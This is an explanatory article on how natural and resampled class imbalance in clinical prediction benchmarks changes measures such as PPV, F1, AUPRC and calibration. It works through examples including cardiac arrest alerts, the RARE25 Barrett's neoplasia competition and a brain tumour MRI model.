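# Natural class imbalance in clinical prediction benchmarks and its effect on clinical utility

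## What is class imbalance in clinical prediction, and where does resampling come in?

A clinical prediction model uses patient data, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results, to estimate a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the probability that an event will happen later. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to refer for further tests, whom to watch more closely and when to start treatment. Researchers publish thousands of such models a year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report them.

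Most outcomes in clinical prediction benchmarks are rare. Class imbalance means that cases with the outcome (positives) and cases without it (negatives) are unequal in number, and the base rate is the share of predictions for which the outcome occurs. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) collects ten clinical datasets with base rates from 1.85% to 35%. At the low end, 1.85% of blood-glucose readings in intensive care showed hypoglycaemia, 3.2% of trial participants with prediabetes died of cardiovascular disease, and 4.6% of patient-days in one intensive care unit were labelled with death within 48 hours. These base rates are shares of readings, people and days, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

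Many researchers balance the classes before they build or test a model. They discard negatives, copy positives or create synthetic positives until the two classes are about equal in size. Methods that add or remove cases in this way are called resampling. The effect of balancing on a model or its reported results depends on the stage at which it is done.

### From a predicted risk to an alert

To act on a predicted probability, someone has to choose a risk threshold, and patients at or above it get the alert, referral or treatment. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% to decide between advanced and conservative surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary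 advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. Clinicians from different countries put reasonable thresholds between 5% and 40%. The choice depends on which mistake is considered worse, and Van Calster and colleagues insist that it should be made for medical reasons, not to optimise a statistic.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks. A benchmark has a fixed dataset, a defined task (which patients, which outcome, over what period), a split into training and test sets, and the scores that everyone reports. Collins and colleagues require that no participant appear in both sets, and say that the test data should represent the population in which the model will be used. The people who assemble the test set also determine its base rate, whether or not they intend to.

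### Ten thousand admissions

Suppose a hospital runs a warning model for cardiac arrest once for each of 10,000 admissions, and the patient has an arrest in 100 of them (1%). This is close to the rate in a study of about 4.5 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over at 170 US hospitals. *Variation Across Hospitals in In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Incidence Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Rasmussen, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 8.5 arrests per 1,000 admissions. Suppose also that the model flags 80% of the patients who will have an arrest and 10% of the others.

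| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of positives that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged, here 8,910 of 9,900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV, or precision) is the share of flagged patients who are positives, here 80 of 1,070, or 7.5%. Staff who answer every alert will see about 13 patients for each one who goes on to arrest. Even with 90% specificity, the model raises false alarms for 990 of the 9,900 negatives, about twelve times the number of true alarms.

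Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, whereas PPV uses a row that spans both columns, so it depends on how many patients are in each column.

Other measures use the predicted risks directly, without a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold, and its value depends on the base rate. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5%, for example, about 5 in 100 should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the model's AUROC, but the predicted risks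 of women with an extremely high risk of cancer would fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

### Why researchers balance their data

The usual argument for balancing starts from accuracy, the share of all patients whom a model classifies correctly. The model in the example correctly classifies 80 positives and 8,910 negatives, an accuracy of 89.9%. A model that flags nobody would have an accuracy of 99%, because it classifies all 9,900 negatives correctly, even though it misses every positive.

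Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) made this argument with mammograms in *SMOTE*. Their dataset held 10,923 normal samples and 260 calcifications, so always answering "normal" is 97.68% accurate. A decision tree, which classifies cases by a sequence of simple tests, was slightly less accurate on the same data, at about 97%, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the method and its uses by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026).

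A related complaint concerns the usual default threshold of 0.5 for turning a probability into a yes or no. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) simulated patients with a base rate of 1%, trained logistic regression models without correcting the imbalance, and applied the 0.5 threshold to 100,000 new simulated patients. The median sensitivity was 0% and the median specificity 100%. On real data from women with ovarian tumours, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour, the same threshold detected only about 30% of the malignant tumours.

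A model can produce such results without having failed to learn, because few patients have a better-than-even chance of a rare event and a well-calibrated model will put few of them above 50%. If the model in the running example were calibrated, its 1,070 flagged patients would have an average predicted risk of 7.5%, equal to the PPV, so its threshold would be below 7.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would remove nearly all of the alerts.

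The complaint about accuracy and the complaint about the 0.5 threshold are the same. If a patient's true risk is *p*, flagging that patient is correct with probability *p* and not flagging is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so flagging improves expected accuracy only when *p* exceeds 0.5. Anyone who uses that threshold, or who judges models by accuracy, is treating a missed arrest and a needless visit to the bedside as equally bad, which hardly any clinician believes. This is why van den Goorbergh and colleagues locate the problem in the measure and the threshold, both of which can be changed, rather than in the data.

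Their reply does not cover every case, because some learning algorithms return a class label or a crude score instead of a usable probability, and some datasets have very few positives. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, trained several kinds of classifier on simulated data with 1,000 variables and 80 training samples. Without correction, all assigned most new samples to the larger class. Lowering the cut-off largely fixed this for some classifiers but did little for others.

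### How the balancing methods work

Take a training set of 2,000 patients, 100 positives and 1,900 negatives, which is the illustration van den Goorbergh and colleagues use.

Undersampling keeps all 100 positives, draws 100 of the negatives at random and discards the other 1,800. This leaves 200 patients, a tenth of the original dataset. Undersampling discards a larger share of the data when the outcome is rarer. For example, with 2,500 patients and a base rate of 1%, it leaves about 25 positives and 25 negatives. Chawla and colleagues also undersampled past equal class sizes, so that a set with 50 positives and 200 negatives could end up with only 25 negatives.

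Oversampling keeps every patient and draws from the 100 positives with replacement until there are 1,900. The dataset then has 3,800 rows, and each real positive appears 19 times on average. The extra rows contain no new information. Chawla and colleagues observed that a decision tree trained on such copies overfits by forming smaller and smaller regions around the same few cases.

They designed SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) to avoid this. It adds artificial positives rather than copies:

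1. Take a real positive, *x*, and find its five nearest neighbours among the other positives.
2. Pick one of the five at random, *x*ᴿ.
3. Draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1.
4. Add a new positive at *x* + *u*(*x*ᴿ − *x*), a point on the line between the two patients.

If *x* is (6, 4) and its neighbour is (4, 3), the difference is (−2, −1), and *u* = 0.5 puts the synthetic patient at (5, 3.5). In the dataset of 2,000, each positive would serve as the starting point 18 times, adding 1,800 synthetic positives to the 100 real ones.

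SMOTE's synthetic patients vary less than real ones. If *x* and *x*ᴿ are independent and have equal variance, a synthetic point has two thirds of the variance of a real positive, because the average of (1 − *u*)² + *u*² is two thirds. Blagus and Lusa showed that the independence assumption holds well in practice when there are very many variables and fails when there are few. Interpolation also suits only continuous measurements. The ovarian tumour data include a count of papillary structures (small growths on the tumour wall), and interpolating between 1 and 2 can give 1.5, which no patient can have. Users must round such values or use a variant of SMOTE for mixed data.

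Class weights leave the dataset alone and change the arithmetic of training. Most models learn by minimising a total penalty for wrong predictions. For a patient with outcome *y* (1 or 0) and predicted risk *p*, a common penalty is

−*w*[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *w* is ordinarily 1 for everyone. To balance the 2,000 patients, a researcher sets *w* to 19 for positives and keeps it at 1 for negatives. The total is then the same as if each positive had been written into the dataset exactly 19 times, so class weighting is close kin to oversampling even though no row has changed.

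The remaining option is to move the threshold, which changes neither the data nor the model. With a base rate of 5%, a researcher might flag everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 5%. Intharah and colleagues group this method with class weights as remedies that act on the algorithm, but unlike class weights, it leaves the predicted risks unchanged.

### Where the ratio can change

Researchers first set the class ratio when they select the cohort, often before considering balance. The ovarian tumour data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues cover premenopausal women who had surgery, of whom 658 of 3,369 (20%) had a malignant tumour. In a later group of women with ovarian tumours used by Van Calster and colleagues, 434 of 894 (49%) had a malignant tumour. The difference did not come from resampling. Entry criteria also affect whether the remaining negatives are easy or hard to classify, so a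 different cohort can change a model's specificity as well as the base rate.

Researchers who deliberately balance classes usually do so only in the training data. Andersen and colleagues, for example, resampled the training data to equal classes and left the test data at their original ratio. Because half the patients in the balanced data have the outcome, the model's predicted risks are too high for the real population unless they are corrected.

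Resampling the test set changes a model's measured performance but not the model itself. For example, randomly removing negatives raises the PPV, although the model would perform no better in clinical use. Resampling can be harmless, as when Blagus and Lusa tested their simulated classifiers on balanced sets but relied mainly on accuracy within each class, which does not depend on the ratio between the classes.

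Researchers often resample before splitting the data into training and test sets. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of published applications of resampling, with medicine the largest field, and read 110 of them in full. Of these, 41 reported resampling only the training data, 46 resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, and 23 did not specify. Results came from resampled test data in 46 papers as well. With SMOTE, resampling before the split changes the test set's base rate and can also leak information about test patients into training, because an artificial patient in the training set may lie on the line between two real patients, one of whom is in the test set.

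Collins and colleagues ask authors who used a class imbalance method to state why and how, and to describe any later recalibration (adjusting the model's outputs so that predicted risks match observed frequencies). They do not explicitly ask for the stage at which the method was applied, so an author can report "we applied SMOTE" without saying which data it changed.

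## What happens to reported performance when negatives are removed from the test set?

Suppose the cardiac arrest model from the example of 10,000 admissions is tested again, with the same threshold, on all 100 patients who had an arrest but only some of the 9,900 who did not. Some of its reported results stay the same, but others change more than tenfold.

### Working out PPV from the base rate

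PPV depends on three numbers: sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and the base rate (π). Pick a patient at random. The patient is a positive with probability π, and the model flags a positive with probability Se, so flagged positives make up Se × π of all patients. The patient is a negative with probability 1 − π, and the model wrongly flags a negative with probability 1 − Sp, so flagged negatives make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). PPV is the flagged positives divided by everyone flagged, which is Bayes' rule applied to an alarm:

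PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

For the arrest model this gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%, the same as the count of 80 in 1,070.

Dividing the flagged negatives by the flagged positives gives the number of false alarms for each true one, which is easier to picture on a ward:

false alarms per true alarm = [(1 − Sp) / Se] × [(1 − π) / π]

The ratio of the false positive rate to sensitivity depends on the model and its threshold, and here it is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. Whoever assembles the test set decides the number of negatives per positive. If they keep a tenth of the negatives, they also keep about a tenth of the false alarms.

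| Base rate | Negatives per positive | PPV | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 89% | 0.125 (one for every eight true alarms) |
| 10% | 9 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 7.5% | 12.4 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.8% | 125 |

An evaluator would keep 100 of the 9,900 negatives to reach a base rate of 50%, or 900 to reach 10%. Discarding negatives only raises the base rate, so it cannot produce the 0.1% row, which describes a setting where arrests are ten times rarer than in the example. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) use the same sensitivity and specificity in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial built on constructed examples, and get the same range of precision, from 0.889 down to 0.008.

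Improving the model's sensitivity would do little to raise its PPV. If the arrest model detected all 100 arrests instead of 80, its PPV at a base rate of 1% would rise only from 7.5% to 9.2%, because the false alarms come from the 9,900 patients without an arrest. To reach a PPV of 89% at that base rate and its current sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.9%. A reader who sees 89% on a balanced test set and expects a similar PPV in the hospital is assuming a false-positive rate about a hundred times lower than the model's real one.

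### Which measures move

Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who are negatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Net benefit is true positives per patient minus false positives per patient, with each false positive weighted by the odds of the risk threshold. At a threshold of 5%, a false positive counts 1/19 as much as a true positive (5/95).

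The table compares the arrest model's performance on the full test set with its performance after 9,800 negatives are removed at random. The values are averaged over the possible random draws. The calibration row applies if the model was well calibrated on the full set.

| Measure | Base rate 1% | Base rate 50% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | Uses positives only, and all of them remain |
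| Specificity | 90% | 90% | A share within the negatives, which random removal preserves |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | Built from sensitivity and specificity alone |
| AUROC | No change | No change | Compares a random positive with a random negative, however many there are of each |
| PPV | 7.5% | 89% | Most false alarms have gone and every true alarm remains |
| NPV | 99.8% | 82% | Most true negatives have gone and every missed positive remains |
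| Accuracy | 89.9% | 85% | An average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by class size |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.84 | Contains PPV |
| AUPRC | Lower | Higher | Contains PPV at every threshold |
| Brier score, if every patient gets a predicted risk of 1% | 0.010 | 0.490 | Averages over all patients, and far more of them now have the outcome |
| Calibration among flagged patients | 7.5% predicted, 7.5% observed | 7.5% predicted, 89% observed | Observed frequency rises and predicted risk does not |
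| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.003 | 0.397 | Counts per patient, and positives are now half of the patients |

Removing negatives to balance the test set makes some measures look worse. NPV falls, and so does accuracy in this case. Accuracy moves towards sensitivity as positives become more common, and this model's sensitivity is lower than its specificity. The Brier score and calibration also look much worse. A doctor who saw only the balanced results would conclude that the model greatly underestimates risk, although its predictions are right for the hospital's actual patients.

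In a small simulation, Baygin and colleagues drew scores for 100 positives and 100 negatives from two overlapping bell curves. They then made a second test set by repeating each negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1%. AUROC was 0.866 on both sets, but average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.51 on the balanced set and 0.01 on the other, so the drop does not mean that the scores had become uninformative. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence on the base rate makes AUPRC a better or worse score for rare outcomes.

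F1 usually rises when negatives are removed from a test set, because the model has fewer chances to raise false alarms. Baygin and colleagues fixed sensitivity and specificity, which is closer to what happens when a test set gains or loses negatives than fixing the number of false positives. F1 fell from 0.842 at a base rate of 50% to 0.016 at 0.1%. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) calls F1 relatively robust against imbalanced datasets, which is true in the narrow sense that F1 doesn't count true negatives, so correctly ignoring many easy cases doesn't raise it. When Baygin and colleagues held false positives at 10 and raised the true negatives from 0 to 10,000, F1 stayed at 0.900.

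Removing negatives makes even the measures that stay the same in expectation less certain. With 9,900 negatives, an observed specificity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 89.4% to 90.6%. With 100 negatives, the interval is about 83% to 94%. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, the narrower interval gives a PPV of 7.1% to 7.9%, and the wider one gives a PPV of about 4% to 13%. Evaluators can later reweight the results to the true base rate, but this does not restore the lost precision. The loss matters most when the outcome is rare, because PPV then depends heavily on small differences in specificity.

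All of this assumes that the evaluator discards negatives at random. If the discarded patients were easier or harder to classify than those kept, specificity and AUROC also change. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between real populations with different base rates. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) simulated populations that differed in how common the causes of a disease were, and both measures changed in every scenario.

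### The same networks at different ratios

The shifts are just as large with trained networks and real images. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues trained one network for each of 30 public medical imaging tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They scored each network on a class-balanced test set, then on other held-out images sampled so that the ratio of the largest class to the smallest ranged from 1:1 to 10:1.

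Accuracy differed by as much as 0.18 between the balanced set and the sampled sets, F1 by as much as 0.46, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and true labels) by as much as 0.32. Calibration error generally grew with the gap between the class ratios. Decision thresholds that the researchers tuned on the balanced set were no longer the best at other ratios. Balanced accuracy and AUROC held steady, as expected.

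A ratio of 10 to 1 is mild by clinical standards, so these shifts are probably smaller than they would be if the outcome occurred in 1% of patients. Few researchers seem to account for them. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating the model.

One response is to report only measures that stay stable when the base rate changes. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, compared 18 measures across 156 data scenarios with different base rates and found that AUROC varied least. Li argues that an evaluation should not change merely because the base rate did, and that PPV and NPV are ways of interpreting a result rather than properties of the model. This is a good reason to use AUROC when comparing models tested on different datasets, but it does not justify leaving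 out PPV, because the nurse who answers the alarms works at one particular base rate. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) gathered the views of 62 experts for *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, and they include balanced accuracy and AUROC among the measures that can look good on imbalanced data despite many false positives. Godau and colleagues, whose experiments favour the stable measures, also accept that measures that vary with the base rate can be much better suited to the clinical interest.

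### RARE25: one system, two PPVs

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that follows long-term acid reflux and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies so doctors can catch and treat early neoplasia (precancerous change or early cancer). Well under 1% of patients progress to cancer each year, so nearly all the images show no neoplasia.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition to build software that detects these rare lesions. Earlier public datasets were small and often balanced. A 2015 competition on the same problem, for example, used 100 normal and 100 neoplastic images. For RARE25, the organisers released training data from two Dutch hospitals, with 2,937 normal images and 158 with neoplasia. Most teams compensated for the imbalance during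 training, for example by showing the network more positives or giving them more weight. The organisers tested the final systems from eleven teams on a hidden set of 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia.

The main score was PPV at 90% recall, the share of a system's alarms that were correct when the organisers set its threshold to detect 90% of the neoplasia images. They calculated it on the whole test set and on 1,000 resampled test sets. Each resampled set had all 23,176 normal images and about 232 neoplasia images, drawn at random with replacement, to make the ratio of normal to neoplasia images 100 to 1.

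The winning system came from a team at the German Cancer Research Center and combined 40 networks. Its PPV was 0.320 on the whole test set, and the median across the resampled sets was 0.035. The network outputs were the same in both cases, and a single false-positive rate accounts for nearly all of the difference:

1. At 90% recall, the system flags 0.9 × 3,232 = 2,909 neoplasia images.
2. If these are 32% of all alarms, there are about 9,090 alarms, of which about 6,180 are false.
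3. The false alarms come from 23,176 normal images, so the false-positive rate is about 27%.
4. At 100 normal images for each neoplasia image, the expected number of true alarms per neoplasia image is 0.9, and the expected number of false alarms is 100 × 0.267 = 26.7.
5. PPV is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 26.7) = 0.033.

The reported PPV is 0.035, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 25%. The small gap is not surprising, because each resampled set has only about 232 neoplasia images and the threshold that catches 90% of them shifts from one draw to the next. On a balanced test set, with one normal image per neoplasia image and the same error rates, the system's PPV would have been about 0.77.

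At 100 to 1, the best system produced roughly 28 false alarms for each true one, although its AUROC on the full test set was 0.920. No team's PPV reached 4%. The practical effect depends on what an alarm triggers. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports a PPV of about 50% to 61% for unselected emergency patients and describes the false alarms as manageable, since an alert mainly moves a scan up the radiologist's queue. An alarm rate like RARE25's would be much harder to tolerate during an endoscopy.

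In the RARE25 test set, 12% of the images collected show neoplasia. The set is therefore enriched, meaning that positives are more common in it than where the software will be used. The organisers describe it as sampled to reflect the low prevalence expected in routine surveillance, but the realistic ratio came from the resampling, which reduced the number of positives and kept every negative. This is a sensible method because the false-positive rate is still calculated from 23,176 normal images, and the 3,232 neoplasia images cover far more kinds of lesion than the 232 needed for a ratio of 100 to 1 could. However, the organisers estimated that ratio and did not observe it in this test set. It is also a ratio of images, so it does not translate directly into false alarms per patient.

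Changing the ratio also changed which team ranked first on one of the scores, AUPRC. The winning team had the highest AUPRC on the whole test set (0.822), while a team from the University of Tokyo had the highest median at a ratio of 100 to 1 (0.532). A benchmark's ratio can therefore affect which model its users pick, as well as how good they think it is.

The base rate cannot explain one drop in the Tokyo team's results. The model's average AUROC was 0.946 on held-out parts of the training data but 0.771 on a separate development set, where PPV at 90% recall was 0.011. A change in the ratio of positives to negatives would not by itself have changed AUROC, so the model must have become worse at telling positive images from negative ones. The team attributed this to differences between hospitals and imaging conditions. Comparing only PPVs would not have separated this problem from the change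 in base rate.

### A test set that was 89% positive

A test set can be heavily enriched with positives even if nobody has resampled it. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict whether a brain tumour would "enhance", or light up, on an MRI scan after an injection of the contrast agent gadolinium. The network used only scans taken without the injection, so if it worked well enough, some patients could avoid the injection. They pooled 11,089 scanning sessions from ten collections of brain tumour images and held out 1,109 for testing. Most tumours in these collections enhance, so 992 of the test cases (89.4%) were positives.

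Sensitivity was 0.915 and specificity 0.744. Ruffle and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out what these figures would mean at other base rates:

| Base rate | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 89.4% (test set) | 0.968 | 0.510 |
| 50% | 0.781 | 0.898 |
| 30% | 0.605 | 0.953 |
| 10% | 0.284 | 0.988 |

On the test set, the model's positive results are almost always right, but its negative results are right only slightly more than half the time. At a base rate of 10%, its negative results are almost always right and most of its positive results are wrong. Negative results matter more for a tool meant to spare people an injection, so the enriched test set made this model look worse. Per 1,000 scans at the test set's base rate, relying on the model would avoid 155 injections and miss 76 enhancing tumours. At a base rate of 30%, which the researchers consider more realistic for follow-up scans, it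 would avoid 546 injections and miss 25 tumours.

These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity would be the same in a population where few tumours enhance, which nobody has tested. They also rest on just 117 negatives. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 0.667 to 0.825, and at a base rate of 10% those limits give PPVs of about 0.23 and 0.37.

Such projections take little effort to make, and other researchers have begun to include them. *AETHER*, a study of a smartphone video system that checks the blood supply of transplanted tissue, reports a PPV of 0.71 among its own patients, 24% of whom had a compromised supply, and projects a PPV of about 0.29 for wards where the rate is 5%.

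Ruffle and colleagues also compared their network with eleven radiologists, reporting a precision of 0.968 for the network and 0.680 for the radiologists. These figures come from different base rates. The network was scored on the full test set, which was 89.4% positive, while each radiologist read 50 positives and 50 negatives. At a base rate of 50%, the network's precision would be 0.781, and its lead would shrink from 29 percentage points to 10. At 89.4%, the radiologists' precision would be about 0.947, given their average sensitivity of 0.749 and specificity of 0.647, and the network's lead would be 2 points. The researchers put balanced accuracy first, which does not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. The network scored 0.830 on that measure and the radiologists 0.698.

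## Which summary scores can be trusted when the outcome is rare?

Benchmarks often rank models by an area under a curve, and the common advice for rare outcomes is to prefer AUPRC to AUROC. This advice is about scoring a finished model on test data, and it applies whether or not anyone balanced the training data.

### Where the advice comes from

When the outcome is rare, classifiers with the same AUROC can differ substantially in precision, the share of alarms that are correct. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.80. One put many positives at the very top of its ranking. The other gave most positives fairly high scores but mixed them with high-scoring negatives. On a test set of 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the second classifier raised about 1,600 false alarms by the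 time it had found half the positives, for a precision of only 24%. The score distributions they used imply that the first would raise about 625, for a precision of 44%.

They also tested real software that searches genomes for microRNA genes (genes for short RNAs that regulate other genes), on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. The program with the best AUPRC, 0.106, had an AUROC of 0.772. Someone who saw only the first program's AUROC would probably greatly overestimate the share of its positive predictions that were right.

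Saito and Rehmsmeier wrote that the test data should ideally have the class distribution of the original population, a condition that people who cite them often leave out. A precision-recall curve shows the performance users will see only if the test set has the base rate they will face.

*VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUROC can mislead when positives are very rare. *TRIAGE*, a framework for reporting on clinical AI, describes precision-recall evaluation as often more informative for rare conditions.

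### Ten patients, two models

A small example shows which rankings the two scores reward. Two models each rank the same ten patients, two of them positive, from highest to lowest risk. Model A ranks the positive patients 1st and 6th, and model B ranks them 3rd and 4th.

AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs that a model ranks correctly, and here there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Model A ranks all eight pairs correctly for its first positive and four for its second, and model B ranks six correctly for each. Both have an AUROC of 12/16, or 0.75.

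Average precision, which estimates AUPRC, averages the precision at each positive in the ranking. For model A, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/6, which average 0.67. For model B, they are 1/3 and 2/4, which average 0.42.

Copying every negative in the test set until there are ten of each gives 80 negatives and a base rate of 2.4%, without changing either model.

| | Positives ranked | AUROC | Average precision, 8 negatives | Average precision, 80 negatives |
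|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st and 6th | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Model B | 3rd and 4th | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Model A's second positive now has 40 negatives above it, so the precision there is 2/42. Model B's two positives each have 20 negatives above them, so the precisions are 1/21 and 2/22.

Model A's average precision is now more than seven times model B's. If staff have time to see only one patient, model A is the better choice, because its top-ranked patient is a positive and model B's is not. If they have to find both positives, they must check 42 patients with model A but only 22 with model B. The AUROCs are equal because AUROC doesn't give either goal more weight.

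### What AUPRC rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, gave a general account of this difference. Pick a positive at random and set the threshold at its score, *t*. Let FPR(*t*) be the share of negatives that score above *t*, F(*t*) the share of all patients who do (the "firing rate"), and π the base rate. Their first theorem is that

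AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(*t*) / F(*t*)]

where E is the average over the positives. Both scores penalise negatives that rank above positives. AUROC counts each of them equally, while AUPRC divides by the firing rate, so false positives cost more when the threshold is high and the model flags few patients.

The formulas reproduce the example's scores. Model A's false-positive rates at its two thresholds are 0 and 0.5, and model B's are both 0.25, so each model averages 0.25. For AUPRC, model A's first positive contributes 0 and its second contributes 0.8 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.67, counting the positive itself as flagged. These average 0.33, and subtracting that from 1 gives an AUPRC of 0.67.

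Their second theorem concerns fixing a mistake, meaning a negative ranked directly above a positive, by swapping the two. Every such fix raises AUROC by the same amount, but a fix near the top raises AUPRC more. Suppose a third model ranks the two positives 3rd and 6th among the original ten patients. Moving either positive up one place raises AUROC by 1/16. Moving the 3rd to 2nd raises average precision by 0.083, and moving the 6th to 5th raises it by 0.033.

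McDermott and colleagues state this second result without conditions, but fixes near the top are worth more only if precision doesn't rise too steeply further down the ranking. The gain from a fix is proportional to the precision at that positive divided by the number of patients ranked above it. If a model ranks four negatives first, then three positives, a negative and a positive, the lower fix is worth slightly more. Useful models rarely produce rankings like that, so the result usually holds in practice.

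The third theorem is about fairness. When the outcome is much rarer in one group of patients than in another, a calibrated model gives the lower-risk group low scores. Most of that group's positives therefore lie far down the ranking, where improvements raise AUPRC little. McDermott and colleagues proved that as the base rate in the lower-risk group approaches zero, the single ranking correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly swap two patients from the higher-risk group.

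They also tested this in a simulation of two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 ways and kept the version with the best score. Selecting on AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting on AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. The simulation had only 100 patients per group, so the 1% group had about one positive.

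The evidence from real data is weaker than the evidence from simulation. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four tabular datasets, including intensive care records, and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. AUPRC favored the higher-risk group more as the gap in base rates widened (rank correlation 0.905 across the eight comparisons), but the effect was mild. The groups' base rates differed by much less than the factor of five used in the simulation.

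They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that do not make it.

### What each side gets right

Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a high AUROC can hide a large number of false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 admissions with 100 cardiac arrests, a model that ranks 100 negatives above all the arrests has an AUROC of 0.990. A better model ranks only ten negatives above them, which cuts false alarms from 100 to 10 when the alert threshold is set to catch every arrest. AUROC rises only to 0.999, while average precision rises from 0.31 to 0.76. Someone comparing only AUROCs might dismiss an improvement that staff would notice.

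McDermott and colleagues are right that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the outcome is. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive, only the top of the list will receive attention, and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. In early cancer screening, the worst mistake is to miss a case by giving it a low score, and AUPRC gives those cases the least weight. They recommend AUROC there, and also for comparing models when nobody yet knows how they will be used. Many clinical tasks with rare outcomes are closer to screening than to choosing molecules, so choosing AUPRC because the outcome is rare will often be a mistake in medicine.

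Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUROC measures how well a model would perform if it were first perfectly calibrated. AUROC therefore doesn't account for calibration errors in the predicted risks, which matter to a hospital that uses those risks without recalibrating them.

### Why AUPRC values don't travel

A random ranking has an average AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset. In a large test set, its AUPRC is about equal to the base rate, because a random selection of patients contains positives in roughly the same proportion as the whole set. The average is higher in small test sets. With two positives among ten patients, it is 0.37 rather than 0.20, because one positive ranked near the top by chance raises the score considerably. In a large test set, an AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore worse than random at a base rate of 35% and far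 better than random at 2%.

*CODE-II* (2025), a large dataset of electrocardiograms, addresses this by reporting the base rate of each diagnosis next to its AUPRC. It describes an AUPRC of 0.60 for a diagnosis with a base rate of 5% as 12 times better than chance. Reporting the base rate is good practice, but the ratio of AUPRC to base rate is not comparable between datasets either. Model A's average precision was 3.3 times the base rate with 8 negatives and 21 times with 80, although its ranking was the same. At a base rate of 50%, the ratio cannot exceed 2.

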